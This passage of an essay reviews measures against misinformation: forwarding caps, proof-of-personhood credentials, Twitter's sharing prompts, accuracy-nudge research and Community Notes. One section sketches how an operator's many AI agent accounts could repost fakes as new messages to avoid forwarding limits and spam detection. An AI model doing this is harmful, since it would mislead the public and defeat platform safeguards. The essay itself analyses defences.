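*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Brazilians cut back on WhatsApp. Participants saw less misinformation but also less political news in general, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The experiment didn't test forwarding caps, but a cap that treats all messages alike would probably also reduce both.

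Temporary limits would delay fewer useful messages. Mozilla proposed its restrictions only for polling days and the month before and after. An exemption for emergency services would help too, as long as the exempt accounts were few and hackers couldn't take them over.

### One person with a thousand accounts

Forwarding limits work because people don't bother to repeat a tedious action. An AI agent will repeat it as often as its operator wants, and one operator can run many agents, each with its own account. If 1,000 of these accounts each belong to five groups with 20 other members, a fake can reach up to 100,000 people before any human forwards it. The agents can post it as a new message every time, so WhatsApp doesn't count it as forwarded.

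Agents can also keep a message spreading once it has started. In groups of six with a cap of one, R is 0.6 if one reader in ten forwards the message. If agents ran 8% of the accounts and always forwarded, the average probability of forwarding would rise from 0.10 to 0.172, and R would be just over 1.

WhatsApp requires a phone number for each account, which makes it somewhat expensive to run many accounts. Poynter (2019) reported that senders might be using foreign SIM cards to avoid its spam controls. The company also looks for accounts that seem automated, and Daniels said in 2018 that it was removing hundreds of thousands of accounts for spam in Brazil. This worked against crude software, but an AI agent that has spent months making ordinary conversation is much harder to distinguish from a person, so account removal becomes another detection problem.

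### Proving that an account belongs to one person

Proof of personhood is a proposed way to limit accounts without having to identify which ones are automated. An issuer, such as a government office, would confirm that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It would then sign a credential tied to a secret number stored only on the applicant's phone.

When she opens an account, her phone would prove to the app that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. The phone would also calculate a tag:

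tag = H(secret number, name of the app)

H is a hash function like the one cameras use to sign photographs. The tag is the same every time she registers with that app, so the app can refuse a second account. Another app would get a different tag, and the two companies couldn't match the tags. If the system worked, a person with a thousand agents would still have one account and the same forwarding cap as everyone else.

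The most serious privacy objection concerns the issuer. To recognise someone who applies twice, it has to keep a record of every applicant, perhaps an identity number or a code derived from an iris scan. People can't change their iris after a leak, as they could a password. The usual reply is that the issuer can store just a scrambled code and never learns where anyone uses the credential. This protects people's activity online but not the fact that they enrolled, and they have to trust the issuer to delete the original scan.

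A government that issues credentials could also refuse them to its critics. Several independent issuers would make that harder, but one person could then get a credential from each. With ten issuers, the limit would be ten accounts per person, which is still far below a thousand.

Others object that people have good reasons to keep separate accounts. A teacher may not want parents to find the account she uses for political organising. The app could allow each person three accounts with unrelated tags. An operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would then need 334 credentials. He might buy or rent them from people who need the money, so the system would make mass posting more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

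People who lack documents or are too frightened to enrol would face the same problem as photographers who can't sign their pictures. A platform could let them keep their accounts with a stricter forwarding cap. That is better than excluding them, but it would slow refugees' and dissidents' messages more than anyone else's. Supporters can fairly answer that a phone number already protects these people poorly, especially in countries where buyers must register SIM cards under their own names, and that a well-designed credential would reveal less.

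The forwarding counter works the same way however realistic a video is, but realistic fakes may undermine enrolment. An issuer that accepts applicants over a video call would have the same weakness as a platform that checks advertisers by video. With perfect fakes, one operator could enrol as thousands of invented people and get a certificate of being human for each. Requiring an office visit or an electronic identity card would prevent this, but would make the system slower to introduce and harder for people in remote places to join.

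## Prompts before sharing: Twitter's experiments and accuracy reminders

A forwarding limit restricts careful and careless users alike. Social media platforms have also tried milder friction that asks people to think before sharing but still lets them share anything. This helps only if thinking leads to a better decision, which it may not when a fake is convincing enough. Twitter (now X) tried two versions in 2020.

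### Opening the article first

Wagner's *Read before you RT* (2020) describes the first experiment, which began that June. Twitter prompted some users to open a linked article before retweeting it to their followers. Twitter could only check whether someone had recently clicked the link on its own service, according to the University of Stirling's *Are you sure you want to share that?*, so the prompt also interrupted people who had read the article elsewhere. Users could ignore the prompt and retweet anyway.

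In September Twitter announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number opening an article before retweeting it had risen by 33%. Some people read the article and then decided not to share it. The Next Web noted that Twitter didn't specify whether people shared less false news. The percentages are also hard to interpret without a starting rate. If one user in ten used to open the article, a 40% rise means about one in seven now does.

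Twitter's prompt to open an article before sharing it can't do much about synthetic video. Someone who wants to share a clip has usually just watched it, and there may be no article to open.

### Steering users towards a comment

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to open a screen that encouraged users to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". Users could still retweet without commenting. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, while the total of the two fell by 20%.

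These figures are consistent only if about 94 of every 100 shares before the change were plain retweets and six were quote tweets. Afterwards there were about 72 retweets and eight quote tweets, a loss of more than ten retweets for each quote tweet gained.

The comments weren't very thoughtful either. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter had hoped people would add context, but they didn't, so it restored the old button on 16 December.

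Twitter compared sharing before and after the change, with no control group, during weeks of record election traffic. It had also stopped recommending some tweets from strangers and restricted its lists of trending topics. The new button probably caused much of the shift, because election news alone wouldn't explain why retweets fell while quote tweets rose. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the figures don't separate true posts from false ones. Twitter said the change had slowed misleading information through "an overall reduction in the amount of sharing".

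Quote tweets of posts that Twitter had labelled as misleading fell by 29%, according to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020). The company attributed the fall to a warning shown to anyone who tried to share those posts. The warning could appear only after Twitter had decided that a post was misleading.

Outside researchers later found drawbacks that the company hadn't reported. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, analysed more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. The new button treated every post identically, but it reduced sharing of news from left-wing outlets more than from right-wing ones, partly because conservative users responded less to it. Visits to news websites also fell.

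A simulation in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) produced a similar result. Friction alone reduced the number of posts without improving their quality. Quality rose when the researchers combined a little friction with learning. They proposed teaching users about the platform's standards at the moment of sharing.

### Why people share falsehoods

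Accuracy prompts are meant to improve what people share without teaching them anything. Typically, a user judges whether one unrelated headline is accurate and then carries on. People are often quite good at telling whether headlines are true when researchers ask them to, but when asked what they would share, the same people choose false headlines almost as readily as true ones, although most say it is important to share only accurate news. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who developed the theory behind the prompts, conclude that people are often thinking about something else, such as whether a post will amuse their friends, and that a reminder brings accuracy back to mind.

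Other researchers think people share falsehoods to help their side. In *The Misleading count*, Pretus, Javeed and colleagues (2024) argue that people believe and spread false claims when party loyalty outweighs their interest in accuracy. A reminder does little for someone who shares a claim despite suspecting it is false. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites an analysis in which a model based on partisan motives explained the sharing of misinformation better than any other single model.

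Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, comparing fact-checks, an extra confirmation click, a request to consider the content carefully, and a general reminder about misinformation. The general reminder worked best, reducing the sharing of false news and increasing the sharing of true news. Their model suggests that such measures work largely by reminding people that sharing a falsehood could embarrass them. If so, prompts may become less effective when fakes are undetectable, because people would no longer risk embarrassment by sharing them.

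Some of the gap between what people believe and what they share may come from how researchers word the questions. Bell and Buchner found that people distinguished better between accurate and inaccurate claims when asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, they would share them than when asked whether they would consider sharing them (*Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, 2024). Inattention could still explain this difference, because the first wording is a small reminder to think about what one knows.

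### Twenty experiments and the replications

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 of their group's experiments on accuracy prompts from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 American participants. The table shows how willing participants were to share headlines, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
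| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| After a prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

Accuracy prompts lowered people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10% and made no clear difference to true ones. Pennycook and Rand also report this as a 72% improvement in discernment, the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines. That percentage is large only because the gap was so small to begin with.

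The researchers included unpublished experiments and analysed all 20 in the same way, so they can't have picked only the successes. But the experiments measured what people said they would share rather than what they actually shared. In the eight experiments that checked whether participants were paying attention, the prompt had no clear effect on the third who failed most of the checks, and people scrolling through a social media feed may well be just as inattentive.

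Other teams have had weaker results. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated a COVID-19 headline experiment with 701 people and found no effect. After adding 882 more people, as their plan required, they found an effect about half the original size. Two of the three researchers also worked on the YouTube prebunking videos, a rival approach, but independent reviewers had checked the study's plan in advance.

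In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), accuracy prompts didn't improve participants' choices about sharing entertaining news, but they did improve the choices of "digital twins", AI models set up to imitate those participants. A platform that tested its prompts only on simulated users would have concluded that the prompts worked.

Researchers who disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on Republicans settled part of the dispute by analysing 21 experiments together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* reports that prompts improved Republicans' discernment in all 70 versions of the analysis, but that the effect was clearly weaker for Republicans than for Democrats in half of them.

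Pretus and colleagues tested an alternative based on party loyalty. They placed a count of "Misleading" marks from other users next to a post's count of likes. When participants believed the marks came from supporters of their own party, the number likely to share a false post fell by about 25%, compared with 12% when the marks came from users in general. Attaching an accuracy question to the post reduced the number by 5%, but the margin of error runs from a 16% fall to a 6% rise, so this result is too imprecise to contradict Pennycook and Rand. Every post in these experiments was inaccurate, so they can't show whether the count would also discourage people from sharing true posts. On a real platform, an organised group could mark a genuine video as misleading within minutes.

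### Advertisements on Facebook and Twitter

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports two field tests that measured what people actually shared. Both delivered the reminders as advertisements, including short videos and tips for thinking critically. Meta staff ran the Facebook test on 33 million Americans in early 2023, and academics ran the Twitter test.

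| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 33,043,471 | 75,763 |
| Reminders shown | About 3 in three weeks | About 3 a day for at least 8 days |
| Short-term result among recent sharers of misinformation | 2.6% fewer shared any in the next hour | 3.7% less low-quality content shared |
| Wider result | No clear effect over three weeks | No clear effect when a fourth experiment is included |

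On Twitter, only about 60% of the people assigned to see the advertisements saw any. Lin and colleagues estimate that the reduction was 6.3% among those who did. Sharing of other posts did not clearly fall in either test, which is an advantage over the quote-tweet button.

The Twitter sample of 75,763 covers three experiments on active users who had recently shared low-quality content. A fourth experiment, on 81,290 people who had not recently shared such content, found no effect. It's reasonable to look for an effect mainly among people who share low-quality content, but a platform that showed the reminders to everyone would show many of them to people whose sharing would not change.

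The Facebook result also depends on the period measured. The researchers who tested an inoculation video on Twitter warn in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* that the same noisy data can show different, even opposite, effects when measured over one hour, six hours or a day. An effect that appears in the first hour and vanishes over three weeks may be real but brief, as Lin and colleagues believe, or partly due to chance.

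Small reductions in sharing can compound. If every user in a chain shares 6.3% less, the tenth round of sharing reaches about 48% fewer people (0.937^10 ≈ 0.52). With a 2.6% reduction, it reaches about 23% fewer. These figures assume that the reminder works equally well on everyone in the chain, but the Facebook data suggest that it would have to reach each person shortly before they decide whether to share. Pennycook and Rand also acknowledge in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* that it is unknown how well prompts work on the few people who share most of the misinformation.

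### Asking for a reason

Some prompts require more effort. In 2020 the psychologist Lisa Fazio asked people to explain why a headline was true or false. According to Roozenbeek and colleagues, this made them less willing to share false headlines. Explaining takes more thought than answering yes or no, but people asked why a realistic video is true can answer that they saw it happen.

*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested prompts aimed at users' emotions. Among people who had chosen to share a piece of disinformation, 66.3% still shared it after a prompt that distracted them and 69.8% after one that asked them to take another perspective, compared with 77.9% after a more conventional prompt. These results probably overstate the benefit because the analysis covered only people who had already decided to share. Anyone who changed their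 mind for any reason counted as a success, and nobody could change in the other direction. The differences between the prompts are more informative than the drop in sharing after each one.

### When the fake looks true

Pennycook and Rand acknowledge the main limitation, which is that a prompt can work only if people can recognise, at least to some extent, that a post is false. Across the 357 headlines they analysed, the less accurate a headline seemed to other people, the more the prompt reduced sharing, with an average correlation of 0.77 across 15 experiments. They also expect prompts to increase the sharing of headlines that are obviously true. By the same reasoning, a prompt should make people slightly more willing to share a fake that seems obviously true.

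Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, came closest to testing this. In his experiment, 525 Colombians saw a deepfake of a dog carrying a baby the way a person would, a real video of a dog with a baby, and a true and a false headline about mpox. An accuracy prompt reduced willingness to share the false headline but not the deepfake. Willingness to share both videos rose slightly, possibly by chance. The result is hard to interpret because the deepfake was cute and harmless, so participants may have believed it or may not have cared whether it was real.

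Caring about accuracy doesn't necessarily protect people either. Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, showed people false claims about cancer prevention, either as text or in a deepfake of a health expert. The deepfake misled people more than the text did, and its effect was especially strong among those who said they were motivated to be accurate. People can take a video as evidence, so those who want evidence may find it more convincing. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tested written claims and found that political bias persisted even when participants had an incentive to be accurate. Participants hadn't seen the claims before, just as viewers wouldn't have seen a newly generated video.

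Looking more closely does little to help people spot fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos, one of them a deepfake, after being warned that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and no other video, about the same as if each had chosen one video at random. Nearly half picked more than one. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), several kinds of lesson in recognising AI images made people less willing to share the fakes they recognised, but not the ones they missed, and this effect was gone two weeks later.

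In a study of 298 American adults, Deng and colleagues found that a warning about deepfakes made people less willing to share a deepfake video but didn't help them identify it. Every participant saw a deepfake, so the warning might have discouraged them just as much from sharing a genuine video.

When people can't tell whether a video is real by looking at it, it could help to consider who made it and whether its claim is plausible. In March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-generated video of missiles destroying buildings in Tel Aviv (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026). The clip appeared days after the first Israeli and American strikes on Iran, so an attack on Tel Aviv was plausible, and his experience gave him good reason to think so. Asking who filmed it would have been more useful than asking whether it was plausible. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*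 (2026) advises people to check who first posted an image and whether independent outlets confirm the event, and missiles landing in a large city would have had thousands of witnesses.

Suppose 40% of users take a prompt seriously. The table gives invented rejection rates for those users and the resulting fall in sharing among all users.

| What users consider | Fakes they reject | Genuine videos they reject | Fall in sharing of fakes | Fall in sharing of genuine videos |
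|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture, when fakes have flaws | 25% | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| The picture, when fakes are flawless | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| The source, when fakes are flawless | 30% | 15% | 12% | 6% |

Once fakes are flawless, only prompts that ask about the source still favour genuine videos. But these prompts also stop more genuine footage from being shared, because some honest witnesses post anonymously.

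An ordinary accuracy prompt may not make people think about the source. In *Trust issues*, such a prompt didn't change which websites adolescents trusted, although it did improve what the older ones shared. A platform could instead ask, "Do you know who filmed this?", and show the earliest copy it has, with any Content Credentials. None of these experiments tested a prompt like that, or any accuracy prompt, on realistic AI footage of a serious event alongside genuine footage. A platform could run that test more easily than anyone else because it could show different prompts to random groups of users and count what they shared.

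### Community Notes

Platforms can attach corrections or context to posts so that users don't each have to work out whether a post is true. On X, volunteers write these as short notes, and X displays a note only after contributors who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. The notes address the post's claim, so a correction that an explosion happened in another country is just as useful whether the video is synthetic or mislabelled.

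*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates how much notes reduce reposts (formerly called retweets). After a note simple enough for an American ten- or eleven-year-old to read appeared, a post gained 47.4% fewer reposts, or 296 fewer on average. Notes that required more than ten years of schooling prevented 178. Writers should probably keep notes short and plain, although simple notes may also work better because they tend to answer simpler falsehoods.

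These estimates cover only the period after a note appears, so a note's total effect depends on how quickly it appears. If a post has already received a fifth of the reposts it would get without a note, a 47.4% cut in the rest prevents 38% of the total. If it has already received four fifths, the same cut prevents only 9%. X could display notes sooner by requiring less agreement among raters, but that would make it easier for partisan groups to attach misleading notes to genuine recordings.

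Platforms also can't attach notes to private messages they can't read. Rojas-Constain's participants were about twice as likely to share most items privately as publicly. An accuracy prompt could still appear in an encrypted app, because it doesn't depend on what the message contains.

When nobody can disprove a video by looking at it, note writers have to rely on the same evidence as a newsroom, such as an earlier copy or witnesses' accounts. They usually get it from work journalists or fact-checkers have already published, so a note on a new video may have to wait for that work. For the fake attack on Tel Aviv, a writer could have cited reporters in the city. For an invented conversation in a private office, there may be nothing to cite except a denial from the person accused, who would probably deny a genuine recording too. Raters from opposing sides are unlikely to agree on a note based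 on that denial, and the video would then circulate without one.
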